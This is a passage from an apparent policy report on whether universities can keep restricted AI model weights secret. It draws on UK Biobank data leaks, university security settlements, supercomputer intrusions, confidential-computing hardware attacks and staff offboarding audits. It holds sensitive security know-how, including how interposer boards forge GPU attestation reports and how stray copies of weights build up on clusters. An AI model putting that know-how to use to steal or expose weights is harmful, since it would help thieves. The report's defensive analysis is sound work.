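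Some researchers approved to use UK Biobank data have published it by accident. Scientific journals often ask authors to post their code online so that others can check the work, and a few authors uploaded participants' data along with the code. UK Biobank first noticed this in 2022. Its chief executive, Collins (2026), wrote to participants that only a small proportion of the more than 20,000 approved scientists had done it, and none on purpose. In March 2026 the Guardian found dozens of cases, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. Rocher and Morley report in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that UK Biobank had sent at least 80 legal takedown notices, and that one file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people.

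Rocher and Morley disagree with Collins about how much harm leaked medical data can do once names are removed. Collins says there is no evidence that anyone has identified a participant against their will, and that the Guardian identified one only because she had supplied personal details for the purpose. Rocher and Morley answer that individual records in such data are often unique, and that the newspaper needed just two easily known facts to find hers. There would be no such argument over model weights, because removing names makes a leaked medical file less harmful, while a leaked model works as well for a thief as it did for the lab.

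The same accident is possible with model weights. GitHub, where much of the Biobank data appeared, blocks ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes, which would stop most weights but might not stop a small adapter. Researchers who publish models tend to use Hugging Face, which accepts very large files. Common training software can upload checkpoints there automatically, and a single setting determines whether the public can see them.

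UK Biobank responded with compulsory training, a tool for checking code before publication and daily automated searches for stray data. Since 2024, nearly all approved researchers have also had to analyse new data on UK Biobank's own cloud platform instead of downloading it. The rules and some technical controls limited their ability to export individual participants' records, but they could download their results, and nobody checked what was in the files.

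The weakness became public within weeks of the Guardian's article. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace that belongs to Alibaba. UK Biobank's staff went through more than 160 listings there. Most offered help with analysis, or statistics that anyone could download free. Three seemed to offer participants' records, and one of these described data on all 500,000 volunteers. UK Biobank (2026) traced the three to projects at Chinese hospitals:

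- At the Second Xiangya Hospital, a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project used a registered colleague's login, exported the data and advertised it.
- At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee, also unregistered, got in through a registered researcher's account.
- A third listing led to a project shared by Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and the China-Japan Union Hospital. UK Biobank has published less about who was responsible.

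Stricter vetting of applicants would not have caught the first two cases, because UK Biobank had never vetted the people who took the data. The checks that Carter and Butchello propose for biological models would not stop a student who borrows an approved applicant's password either. Stricter login controls would help, but a colleague willing to share a password may also be willing to read out a login code from their phone.

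Hosted access didn't prevent the leak either, since the data left a platform that UK Biobank itself controlled. A host has to stop protected files from leaving, and UK Biobank had postponed the controls for that. Its oversight committee says such an export should no longer be possible once a person or program inspects each file before it leaves the platform. The platform closed after the incident and will stay closed until these checks are in place. Staff will check files by hand at first, and UK Biobank plans to automate the checks in early 2027.

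UK Biobank already employed a company to watch the internet and the dark web for its data, but it learned of the listings from a stranger. It wrote to the institutions and to Alibaba on 17 April and asked the British government for help on 20 April. By the next morning, the listings it had reported seemed to be gone. A week was fast enough for medical records that nobody appears to have bought, but it would be far too slow for model weights.

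Much about the incident is still uncertain. UK Biobank believes that no sale took place, but says it depends heavily on the institutions' own accounts, has had little chance to verify them, and doesn't know who stood to gain. The official story has also changed once. According to The News' *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China*, a minister first said that three institutions had downloaded the data legitimately. The committee's report in June instead described unregistered people using borrowed accounts. The campaign group medConfidential, in *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, calls that report neither comprehensive nor forensic. UK Biobank has the platform's logs back to mid-2024, but warns that they may be incomplete.

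The older downloads may be the larger problem. Many research groups still hold copies from before 2024, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*. The committee wants the groups to confirm that they have deleted data from finished projects, and auditors to check a selection of them. The contract already allowed such audits. A developer that writes an audit clause into an agreement for weights should therefore also choose the auditors and pay them.

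Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, conclude from the incident that data custodians rely too much on review before granting access. They would keep that review but continue oversight for as long as anyone has the data. They also want an institution to be accountable for what happens to the data after access is granted, since logs are of little use if nobody has to act on them. This seems right for model weights, although continuing to oversee a copy on someone else's machine is much harder than overseeing a platform.

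### Georgia Tech and Penn State

UK Biobank found out what had happened, but a supplier that relies on a university's attestation of its own security may not learn of a failure for years. The US government has accused two universities of misstating their security under defence contracts, and both paid to settle. Neither admitted liability, and no court decided whether the accusations were true.

The Georgia Tech case concerned the Astrolavos Lab, which does cyber-defence research for the Defense Department. According to the US Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the lab had no system security plan until at least February 2020, and until December 2021 the university failed to install, update or run antivirus software on the lab's desktops, laptops, servers and networks. The lab's staff were computer security specialists, so ignorance can't have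 been the reason. According to The Record's *Georgia Tech settles with DOJ over allegations of lax cybersecurity*, prosecutors quoted a 2019 email in which the lab's head called antivirus software on its machines "a nonstarter". The lab had some reason to object, since antivirus software deletes the kind of malicious software it studies, but the government maintained that the contracts required it anyway.

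In December 2020 Georgia Tech sent the department a security score of 98 out of 110, supposedly for the whole campus. The government alleged that the score was false because Georgia Tech had no campus-wide IT system and had calculated the score for a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment, not for any system that would hold the department's information. A 98 would exceed the 88 that CMMC now requires for a conditional pass, so someone who saw only the score would have thought Georgia Tech was one of the safer places to send sensitive material.

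In the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, Georgia Tech's research corporation "strictly denies the allegations". The university told reporters that the government had mischaracterised its commitment to cybersecurity, and that it was glad to avoid the distraction of a lawsuit. Its main legal argument was that the contracts were for basic research, which is exempt from some of the rules, according to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025). The Record reports that Georgia Tech did acknowledge having no security plan for the lab until nearly four years after the first contract.

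Even if Georgia Tech was right about basic research, its argument shows that a university can sincerely believe for years that a requirement doesn't apply to a lab while the supplier assumes it does. Terms for holding weights would leave less room for this disagreement if they listed the machines and the controls on each one instead of referring to a standard.

Penn State's case may be more typical. It covered 15 contracts and subcontracts with the Defense Department or NASA between 2018 and 2023. The university had admitted in its scores that some controls were missing. The government alleged that the university then gave false dates for when it would put them in place and didn't pursue its plans of action for doing so, according to the US Department of Justice's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*. It also alleged that Penn State had used an outside cloud provider that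 didn't meet the Defense Department's requirements. NIH also relies on plans of action for genomic data.

In both cases the government learned of the problem from an insider. Two members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team brought the first lawsuit, and the former chief information officer of Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory brought the second. The False Claims Act lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The Georgia Tech pair received $201,250 and the former Penn State officer $250,000, between a fifth and a quarter of each settlement.

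A private developer that sends weights to a university would not have this protection, because the Act covers false claims for government money. A system administrator who knew that the university's attestation was untrue could not expect a reward for reporting it and might lose their job. The developer could offer a confidential way to report problems, but it would do better to inspect the machines itself.

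The penalties were also mild. Georgia Tech received more than $30 million under the two contracts and paid back less than 3 per cent of it. Neither settlement required the university to improve its security. Julie Bracker, the lawyer who represented the whistleblowers in both cases, says her firm has more than a dozen similar cases under seal. She earns her living from such cases, and the sealed ones may not all involve universities.

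If the allegations behind the two settlements are even roughly right, the cases show that a supplier can't tell an honest university from a careless one by reading its paperwork. Two settlements are too few to show how many universities misreport their security, and most may well be honest. The government did not allege in either announcement that anyone stole information because of the missing controls.

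### Thefts that nobody notices

Most of the confirmed thefts from universities involve personal data held in administrative systems. Criminals know how to make money from such data, and the whole campus has to be able to reach those systems. Research machines may have fewer confirmed thefts because they are safer, or only because fewer people are watching them. Vanderbilt knew it had intruders because they locked its files and announced themselves. A thief who only copied a file would do neither, and the university would still have its copy, so it might not notice the theft.

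Even a careful investigation may not establish what intruders took. In late 2018, intruders began a break-in at the Australian National University, which discovered it only the following spring. They had entered the systems for staff, finance and student records and covered their tracks well. In an unusually frank published report, the university concluded that they had taken much less than it first feared, but it could not determine exactly which records. It found no sign that they had touched research.

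The absence of known thefts of research files is therefore only weak evidence that universities keep them safe. It is some evidence that the files are safe from leakers who publish what they take, since people quickly notice a published model, as they did with LLaMA. But it is almost no evidence that they are safe from a state or terrorist group that wants to keep the model to itself.

UK Biobank's takedown notices are one of the few records that can be used to estimate how often researchers expose data by accident. Some 80 notices over about four years, among 20,000 approved researchers, come to roughly one per thousand researchers a year. At that rate, a lab where 15 people could reach the weights would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of an accidental exposure each year. The true figure for weights could be lower, because a lab would be handling one file that everyone knew to be dangerous.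 But the estimate covers only accidents that UK Biobank spotted on public websites, so it leaves out borrowed passwords, deliberate theft and undiscovered copies.

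## Whether a shared computing cluster can keep a model secret

A lab can run a small model on one machine in a locked room. But many labs have no suitable machine, and larger models need more GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) than one group can usually afford. Most university researchers who receive weights will therefore want to put them on their university's shared cluster, as researchers at Boston University do with AlphaFold 3.

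### How a cluster works

A cluster is a group of servers, called nodes, joined by a very fast network. Some are huge, but a typical university's is modest. In 2020, for example, the University of Bath's cluster, Balena, had 3,000 processor cores and 400 users, half of them students (Davenport 2026, *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers*).

An ordinary piece of work goes through these steps:

1. The researcher connects from a laptop to a login node, which many people use at the same time. Large files go in and out through separate data transfer nodes.
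2. The researcher submits a job, a short script that states which program to run, on how many GPUs and for how long.
3. A program called the scheduler puts the job in a queue and starts it when enough nodes are free. Jobs from different groups may share a node.
4. The job reads its data from a shared file system, which every node can see, and writes its results there.

Administrators run the cluster from management machines that ordinary users can't log in to. The administrators have root access, which means full control over a computer, including the ability to read any file on it.

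Shared computing clusters are designed primarily for speed. *High-Performance Computing Security*, a NIST guide (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), explains that data transfer nodes often have no conventional firewall in front of them because it would slow the traffic. Nodes can also read each other's memory directly, which bypasses some of the operating system's protections. Users write and install their own software and often share it with other teams. This design suits work with climate simulations and telescope images, where slow computing is a bigger problem than leaked data.

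The shared file system is the main difficulty in keeping a model secret. The storage servers generally rely on the operating system of the requesting node to check who is asking for a file. Guo and colleagues warn that file permissions and the operating system are often the only barriers between users, and that someone with root access on one node may effectively have it on all of them. The secrecy of a weights file can therefore depend on the security of nodes that the lab has never used.

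### One weights file after a month

Suppose a doctoral student has permission to study a restricted model with 10 billion weights, stored in a 20-gigabyte file, and does nothing unusual.

On the first day the student downloads the file to their home directory, then copies it to the project folder for colleagues. Another copy goes in scratch space, fast storage for temporary files, so that programs run faster. A colleague packs the weights and the model's software into a container, a bundle that runs the same way on any machine. The build tool keeps another copy in a hidden cache in the student's home directory, because the colleague is using the student's script. When the student runs the model on four nodes, each node first copies the file to its own disk.

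Over the next three weeks the lab fine-tunes the model three times. Each run saves ten checkpoints to scratch storage, and the student copies the best one from each run to the project folder. The computing centre backs up home directories and project folders to tape every night.

| Where | Complete copies | Who can read them, besides administrators | What deletes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download in the home directory | 1 | The student | The student |
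| Project folder | 1 | Everyone in the project group | Someone in the group |
| Scratch space | 1 | Whoever the student's settings allow, sometimes every user | Automatic deletion of old files, for example after 90 days |
| Container and build cache | 2 | The project group; the student | Someone who remembers they exist |
| Disks of four nodes | 4 | The student's jobs, and later users if the clean-up fails | A clean-up script when the job ends |
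| Checkpoints on scratch | 30 | As for scratch | A limit in the training program, or automatic deletion |
| Fine-tuned versions in the project folder | 3 | Everyone in the project group | Someone in the group |
| Snapshots of home and project folders | 0 at first | Whoever could read the original | Expiry, for example after 30 days |
| Backup tapes | 7 | Anyone who can have the files restored | Expiry, months or years later |

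The lab now has 49 complete copies, 13 of the original model and 36 of fine-tuned versions. Together they take up about a terabyte. Snapshots, which record a folder as it stood at one moment, add nothing to the count until someone deletes a file, which the snapshot then keeps.

At the end of the project, the student deletes the download, the project copy and the scratch copy, and the university certifies in good faith that it has destroyed the weights. The certificate is false, because even if automatic processes delete all the snapshots and scratch files, 12 copies remain: the container, its cache, the three fine-tuned versions and the seven files on tape.

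Automatic deletion can also create copies. Guo and colleagues note that it forces users to move their results to longer-term storage, where files stay for years, or to archives that keep them for decades. But many clusters don't back up users' data by default, which is inconvenient for most researchers but leaves fewer copies of the weights to protect.

A lab and a computing centre that plan ahead can end up with far fewer copies. The centre can keep one read-only copy in a folder without snapshots or backups and have every job read it from there. The lab can leave the weights out of its containers and set the training program to overwrite each checkpoint with the next. The month would then end with four copies, the original and three fine-tuned versions. Jobs would start more slowly, and the student would lose the earlier checkpoints, which are needed for some studies of how a model changes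 during training.

### How an outsider, or another user, could reach the file

The simplest way for a model to leak from a shared cluster is through a mistake. Each file has separate permissions for its owner, a group and everyone else, and the owner can change these in seconds without asking anyone. A student who wants to help a colleague in another department may open a folder to every user of the cluster and forget to restrict it again. Users of a login node can often see each other's commands too, so someone outside the project may learn that the model is there.

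Login keys are a more serious problem. Most researchers connect with a pair of SSH keys. The public key goes on the cluster, and the private key should stay on the researcher's own computer, protected by a passphrase. But the program that creates the keys accepts an empty passphrase, and Davenport points out that administrators can't tell whether a user has set one, or even which machines hold the private key. Researchers with accounts at several centres often store private keys on one cluster so that they can reach the next, alongside files that list the other machines they use. An intruder who gets into one account may therefore be able to get into several more.

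Software flaws matter more on a cluster than on most company servers. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the file permissions, and some flaws in it let an ordinary user become root. An outsider attacking a company has to gain access before using such a flaw, but hundreds of people on a cluster already have accounts and permission to run their own programs.

In 2026, several of these flaws in Linux, the operating system most clusters use, led computing centres across Europe to restrict or suspend access. On 30 April EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, disabled all its login machines (SCITAS, *Security Incident*, 2026). Norway restricted its national clusters the same morning and had patched three of them by evening (Sigma2, *Security incident, copy.fail*, 2026). In early July the Vrije Universiteit Brussel closed its clusters for a weekend over another flaw and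 found no sign of an intrusion (VUB-HPC, 2026). Later that month Italy's national computing centre suspended logins to all its clusters (Cineca, *Temporary suspension of access to Leonardo, G100, Pitagora, EFGW login nodes*, 2026).

These centres acted quickly, and some probably did better than many companies would have. But Lausanne and Brussels let jobs already on the machines continue, so a hostile program submitted earlier would have kept running. Closing access also doesn't protect against zero-days.

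Some centres took much longer. TUHH computer center's *HPC Partially/Fully Shut Down* (2026), a notice from Hamburg University of Technology dated 15 May, announced that all its GPU nodes would go offline. The centre reported every node available again on 20 July, after also dealing with an overdue file system update. A university that always closes its cluster until it has a fix will sometimes lose weeks of research, but staying open leaves the weights exposed to any user who can exploit the flaw.

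Administrators with root access can read a model's weights without exploiting a security flaw. A cluster may have half a dozen people with this access, plus engineers from the companies that supplied the hardware.

Finally, a GPU holds the weights in its own memory while it runs a model, and some of that data may remain when the next user's job starts. In January 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that a program could recover another user's chatbot responses from uncleared memory on some Apple, AMD and Qualcomm chips. It found no such problem on Nvidia chips, which most clusters use. This is probably the easiest of the weaknesses here to fix. Guo and colleagues recommend resetting GPUs between jobs.

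### The 2020 intrusions

In May 2020 intruders broke into academic supercomputers in several European countries. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the University of Edinburgh took ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, offline and had to replace every password and SSH key. A Der Spiegel journalist counted at least nine attacked machines in Germany and said the intruders had root access to at least one, according to Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers*. A European research computing network's response team described an attacker "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials".

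Davenport, a mathematician who led the response at Bath, has published a candid timeline. A warning about ARCHER reached Bath late on 11 May, under an uninformative subject line, while the manager of Bath's cluster, Balena, was on paternity leave. The next day the team found that one affected account had access to Balena, and it blocked outgoing connections. On 13 May it concluded that the intruders had got in, and it took the cluster offline. The team later treated 3 May as the start of the attack, so the intruders may have had access for ten days. Bath's email system had been marking messages about the incident as spam.

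The team found that the intruders had made preparations for something, but had no evidence of whether they had taken anything. Another centre reported that its intruder had gained root access and left what was probably a tool for altering logs, which would make it harder to tell whether anything was taken. Bath reopened Balena on 22 May without knowing which flaw the intruders had used, and Davenport says that six years later people outside classified circles still don't know.

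The press and the European response team blamed criminals who wanted to mine cryptocurrency. Davenport and others suspect that the mining may have been camouflage. The motive matters less to an owner of weights than the access, because an intruder with root could have copied any file on the system, even if they came to mine coins.

Balena ran an old, frozen version of its operating system, and the company that built the cluster had gone out of business. Bath updated it once a year, because jobs could run for a week and clearing them from the machine took at least that long. Davenport thinks more frequent updates wouldn't have helped in this case, because the flaw seems to have been a zero-day. Bath did have a sound rule against putting sensitive data on the cluster.

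The Flemish universities' computing centres found no sign of an intruder but still revoked every SSH key that users had uploaded before 20 May, according to VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020).

### Lengau, Fugaku and Tianjin

The same kinds of attack continue. On 25 May 2026, users of Lengau, South Africa's main research cluster, noticed that it was running slowly. The operators shut the nodes down, restored their original software and reopened the cluster. Five days later they had to take it offline again. Intruders had installed cryptocurrency-mining software, and the operators told users that passwords, private keys and data on the file system had likely been compromised, according to MyBroadband's *South Africa’s flagship supercomputer hacked* (2026). The research council that runs the centre later said there was no evidence that anyone had compromised users' research data.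 Both statements can be true, since intruders who can read the data may leave no evidence that they did.

*Cause of breach on SA's supercomputer revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the responsible minister blamed the breach of Lengau, South Africa's supercomputer, on weaknesses in an ageing system. The original suppliers no longer fully supported some of its parts. Universities often keep clusters for as long as they work, so Lengau is unlikely to be the only one in that condition.

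The most serious recent case was at a much better funded institution, the Japanese research institute RIKEN. Between 10 and 13 November 2026, intruders attacked its Fugaku supercomputer, which was once the world's fastest and serves scientists across the country. *Japan Shuts Down Fugaku Supercomputer After Cyberattack* (Jungco, 2026) reports that they got in through a public dashboard. According to *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer* (Udinmwen, 2026), they planted malware and stole the credentials of more than 4,500 users, and a week later RIKEN still didn't know what had left its network.

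The thieves also took hundreds of private keys to other supercomputers and cloud accounts, according to ServerNews' *Из систем суперкомпьютера Fugaku украдены сотни закрытых ключей* (2026). The announcement it links to gives the number as 430 and says the intrusion also affected RIKYU, RIKEN's new AI research machine, which has 1,600 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs (RIKEN, 2026). A university that had never heard of the incident could therefore have had an intruder with a valid key on its cluster, much as Bath did in 2020.

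A larger breach has been alleged but not confirmed. In April 2026 someone offered to sell more than ten petabytes of data, including Chinese defence documents, allegedly from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. Yee reports in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers* that the centre serves over 6,000 clients. If the allegation is true, this is the clearest example of how one intruder on a shared machine can reach many organisations' secrets.

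None of these reports mentions stolen model weights, but they do show that intruders repeatedly get deep enough into research clusters to copy them.

### NIST's guidance and what the defences cost

In May 2026, NIST published the final version of an overlay, a document that adapts its general security rules to clusters (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). The overlay adjusts or comments on 60 controls from NIST's main catalogue, and one of its stated aims is to safeguard AI models. A contract that cites only NIST SP 800-171 doesn't make the overlay binding, so a developer would have to cite both.

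Much of NIST's draft *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) explains where ordinary security rules don't fit. It requires multifactor authentication to enter a cluster but not to move between its nodes. It accepts that encrypting traffic inside the cluster may be impractical for now, and that scanning a large file system for malware is often infeasible. It also says that a cluster serving several separate tenants may need further rules of its own. That arguably describes every university cluster that a lab with dangerous weights would share with unrelated users.

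Clusters produce so many log entries that NIST's draft suggests giving logs from the management machines the highest priority, then those from the login nodes, and those from storage and computing the lowest. This is a particular problem for weights, because their owner most wants to know who opened the file, and that record comes from storage and computing. The lab could ask for full logging of only the folder that holds the weights, which would be a small burden compared with logging everything.

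**Dedicated nodes** keep other people's programs away from the weights while a job runs. The scheduler can give a job whole nodes and clear them afterwards, which wastes little capacity if the job would fill them anyway. Reserving nodes permanently can waste much more: if a lab trains for one week a month, its GPUs sit idle for the other three while other groups wait. Neither arrangement protects the weights file on shared storage when no job is running.

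Encrypted storage helps keep a model secret if the lab holds the key and the computing centre doesn't. Most clusters that encrypt their disks use one system for everybody, which protects the data if a disk is stolen but doesn't separate one user's data from another's. Guo and colleagues recommend separate keys for users or groups, and say that even an administrator then can't read the data. That is true of the stored file, but not of the decrypted weights in memory while the model runs. A lab with its own key can also make every encrypted backup unreadable by destroying the key, wherever the tapes are. But its researchers have to manage the key, and if they lose it they lose their work.

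**Limits on outgoing traffic** conflict most directly with the purpose of a cluster. A 20-gigabyte file leaves in seconds over a fast connection, and NIST says the normal flow of data in and out can overwhelm standard monitoring tools. A cap on the whole cluster would stop other users, such as astronomers, from working. A computing centre could instead block all outside connections from the nodes that run the restricted model and have someone approve each result before it leaves. The researchers would then have to request every software package in advance and lose some of the speed that made them choose the cluster.

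Faster updates would help against known flaws. A centre can keep spare login nodes and switch users to updated ones, as Bath now does. It can also update computing nodes in batches as jobs finish. Shorter time limits on jobs make this easier, but a training run must then stop and restart from a checkpoint more often, so the lab needs somewhere safe to keep its checkpoints.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

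All these defences leave the administrators, and anyone who gains their rights, able to read the weights while the model runs. Confidential computing is meant to remove that ability. Intel and AMD build it into server processors, and Nvidia first offered it on a GPU with the H100. It works roughly as follows:

1. The node's main processor starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside the real one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. Administrators of the node can switch the virtual machine off, but they can't read its memory.
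2. The GPU starts in a protected mode that blocks the rest of the node from its memory. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on another key and encrypt the data they exchange.
3. The processor and the GPU each produce a report on the software and settings they started with, and sign it with a key that only a genuine chip should have.
4. The developer's server, which can be anywhere, checks the signatures and compares the reports with what it expects. Engineers call this remote attestation. It has nothing to do with a university's attestation that it meets a standard, because the evidence comes from the hardware.
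5. If everything matches, the server sends the virtual machine the key to the weights. The virtual machine decrypts them in protected memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted connection.

The cluster's file system holds only the encrypted file. If the virtual machine also encrypts its checkpoints before saving them, a thief who took all 49 copies in the example above could not use any of them. An intruder who became root on the node would be in the same position as an administrator. This is a large improvement on an ordinary cluster.

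The protection doesn't stop researchers from copying the weights out of the virtual machine if they can run any program they like inside it. The developer could supply a sealed virtual machine that offers only vetted functions, which is one of the interfaces RAND suggests for SL3. That would come close to RAND's sealed device, but with much weaker physical protection, and flaws in the software inside could still leak the weights.

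Benchmarks on single H100 chips have mostly found that confidential computing slows large language models by a few per cent. The slowdown is larger when a job moves a lot of data between chips or nodes, since each transfer may need encryption. Many university clusters also have older GPUs that don't support confidential computing, and most run jobs directly on the nodes instead of in virtual machines. The computing centre would have to set up some nodes differently and maintain them separately.

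### Attacks with a circuit board

In autumn 2025, three teams showed that someone with physical access to the machine can defeat much of this protection. Each team used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket.

Battering RAM, an attack that researchers from KU Leuven and the universities of Birmingham and Durham wrote up for a 2026 security conference, uses a device that cost about $50 to build. The device secretly redirects the processor's requests to different places in memory. It broke the protections of both Intel and AMD on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap, by a group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, instead recorded the encrypted traffic to DDR4 memory and recovered a key that an Intel processor uses to sign its reports. The attack worked because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in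 the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values and gradually work out what they are.

TEE.fail, by an overlapping group, extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, using equipment that cost under $1,000. It matters most for AI models because the researchers used stolen signing keys to forge the reports that Nvidia's system also relies on, so an unprotected GPU could pass for a protected one. A developer's server that accepted a forged report would send the attacker the key to the weights.

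Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, so a developer needs to find out who has physical access to a confidential machine before sending weights to it. An attacker outside the university could also forge a report, using a key extracted from their own server at home. The developer should therefore accept reports only from machines it has registered, and should check that those machines are where the university says they are.

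A university can defend against these attacks fairly cheaply. An attacker has to open the server, fit the board and collect data, which is hard to do in a locked cabinet with a camera and an alarm. Technicians, electricians and suppliers' engineers can enter most campus machine rooms, but few of them need to open a particular cabinet. Confidential computing therefore lets the university supervise the few people who need physical access to the machine, instead of trusting many people not to misuse their logins.

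### Which configurations could hold restricted weights

The table uses Carter and Butchello's risk levels for biological models. The ratings are judgements based on the assumption that the university also meets the other conditions for each level, which for levels 3 and 4 include a serious attempt by outsiders to steal the weights.

| Configuration | Who could still copy the weights | Models it could hold |
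|---|---|---|
| Shared cluster with ordinary settings | Administrators, intruders with root, and any user who finds an open folder | AlphaFold 3 and others that need little protection |
| Shared cluster that meets all 110 requirements, with whole nodes for each job, one logged folder and separate encryption keys | Administrators and intruders with root while the model runs; the researchers | Level 3 at most |
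| Separate nodes and storage, with their own logins and administrators | Those administrators; the researchers | Level 3 |
| Sealed virtual machine with confidential computing, in a locked cabinet | Someone with time alone with the hardware, or who finds a flaw in the sealed software | Possibly level 4, for research that needs only the vetted functions |
| One offline machine in an isolated room | An authorised person who gets a storage device past the search | Level 4, if the model is small |

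The second row is the hardest to judge. A well-run cluster could keep a level 3 model safe from careless colleagues and most criminals, but one kernel flaw would undo nearly all of its defences at once. A developer should accept such a cluster only if the computing centre has promised in writing to stop the restricted jobs and lock the folder within hours of learning of a kernel flaw, even if the rest of the cluster stays open. Events in 2026 suggest the centre would have to do this several times a year.

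Few universities seem to consider the main cluster suitable for their own regulated data. CASC's *NIST SP 800-171*, a guide for research computing centres, says most institutions set up a separate environment for CUI. No configuration in the table suits a frontier model that needs SL4.

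## Students, visitors and staff who leave

The security of even an offline machine in a locked room depends on the people who can enter the room, and at a university those people change often. Anyone who leaves may take a copy of the weights, keep a working login, or forget about a laptop in a drawer.

### Who works in a lab, and for how long

Almost everyone in an academic lab except the principal investigator is there temporarily. Doctoral students tend to stay longest. People who earned a computer science doctorate in the United States in 2024 typically took between five and six years from the start of the programme, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. British students usually take three or four. Postdocs, who have finished a doctorate but don't yet have a permanent post, typically get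 renewable contracts of one to three years. Master's students and visitors stay from a summer to a year. Some labs employ a permanent staff scientist, but many can't afford one.

If a lab has eight doctoral students who stay five years each, two postdocs who stay two years, and four master's students or visitors who stay one year, an average of 6.6 people leave each year (8/5 + 2/2 + 4/1). If the lab replaces everyone who leaves, 33 newcomers join the original 14 over five years, so 47 people will have had access, although only 14 have it at any one time.

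| Who may use the weights | At one time | Leavers a year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the lab | 14 | 6.6 | 47 |
| Doctoral students and postdocs only | 10 | 2.6 | 23 |
| Three named people: two doctoral students and a postdoc | 3 | 0.9 | 7 or 8 |

The four short-term places account for half of the 47. Leaving them out is therefore the least disruptive improvement a lab can make, and little research would be lost, since someone who stays a year has barely learned the system before leaving. The length of a doctorate has much less effect on the total, which would fall only to 46 if doctoral students stayed 5.7 years instead of five.

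The experts RAND consulted disagreed over whether an organisation must cut access to the low tens of people. The illustrative lab would meet that limit on any given day but exceed it over five years, so an agreement should also limit the total number of people who ever get access. For a two-year project, a lab could keep that total to three by choosing three people who will stay for all of it.

### What has to happen when someone leaves

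Disabling a person's university login is the obvious step, but it leaves a good deal undone.

| What the leaver has | What someone must do | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster account | Close it and cancel any queued jobs | Blocking the password may not block a login by SSH key |
| SSH keys | Delete the public keys | The leaver may have added one to a shared project account |
| Shared passwords and access tokens | Replace them | Scripts that use the old ones stop working, so people put it off |
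| Laptops, drives and phones | Collect or wipe them | The university doesn't own a student's personal laptop |
| Cloud storage | Remove the person from shared folders | Synchronised copies stay on their computer |
| Fine-tuned models and adapters | Delete them or transfer them to a named colleague | They may be in the leaver's personal account on a model-sharing site |
| Door card | Cancel it | A separate office usually runs the doors |

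None of these steps recovers a copy that someone made before leaving. The university can ask them to sign a statement that they have kept no copies, which may prompt an honest person to check an old drive but won't stop someone who intends to keep one.

A computing centre can give every account on the project an expiry date. If the principal investigator has to renew each account every three months, access ends even when nobody remembers to remove it. Universities can also plan for departures more easily than companies, because they usually know roughly when a doctoral student will finish. A student who has completed the experiments and is writing the thesis seldom needs the weights, so the lab can remove access months before the student leaves.

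### How well universities remove access

Public audits give some idea of how often this goes wrong. However, they mostly examine employees and administrative systems, and none of those below covers model weights.

The Illinois Auditor General tested whether the University of Illinois promptly removed access for people who left. The university was late for 25 of the 60 health records system users tested, removing their access 9 to 191 days after they left. It was also late for 2 of the 40 finance system users tested, who kept their access for 24 and 73 days. The delays occurred because departments were slow to tell human resources, which was slow to tell the IT security team. The auditors recommended removing access within seven business days for health records and 20 for finance.

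If those failure rates applied to the illustrative lab, between 2 and 14 of the 33 people who left over five years would keep access for weeks or months. If access were limited to three named users at a time, four or five would leave over the same period, and probably no more than two would have their access removed late. These estimates are rough, since a small project with a watchful investigator may remove access more promptly than a hospital.

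UT San Antonio's *Offboarding Audit* (2026) is more detailed about the causes. The auditors looked at people who left between September 2024 and April 2025, and found that human resources, payroll and the office that cancels credit cards did their parts well and on time. Elsewhere there were gaps:

- Eight former employees still had working door cards. The system that tells the security office about departures skips anyone whose account is on hold, for example because of a lawsuit, and the departments hadn't told the office themselves.
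- Three former staff accounts still belonged to groups that appeared to give them extra rights on local workstations, access to print servers, or access to material for all faculty and staff. The login system doesn't track such changes, so nobody could tell when or why this had happened.
- The university let leavers keep up to 16 kinds of group membership without a current policy on which ones. Five of the 16 had no description.
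- The inventory listed 18 items of equipment as being with 14 people who had gone.

Departments had a checklist for all this, but human resources didn't require them to complete it. The numbers are small, and they can't be turned into a failure rate because the audit doesn't give the total number of leavers. The university set dates for fixing each problem, the last in July 2026.

San Antonio's auditors left employees who had previously been students for a separate audit. One of the groups that management agreed to review is labeled "Student (never expires)". Former students have sensible reasons to keep some kind of account, such as ordering transcripts, but a lab can't assume that a student's access ends at graduation. Visitors' access may be even harder to remove, because some visitors are never entered in the payroll or student systems that would trigger a removal.

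Other audits found similar problems. The University of Texas at Tyler's *Employee Off-Boarding Audit* rated late removal of access a high risk and called for the university to define who is responsible for each step. At Governors State University, the Illinois Auditor General's *State Compliance Examination* for 2025 repeated a finding of weak system access controls first made in 2021. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the University of Arizona misspent $78,000 because nobody took a former employee off the payroll, and an idle account on a cluster would be easier to overlook than a salary.

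One of the two personnel requirements in NIST SP 800-171 is to protect systems when people leave or change jobs. That requirement sets no deadline, while the illustrative agreement for weights requires access to be removed on the same day.

### Insiders who take material on purpose

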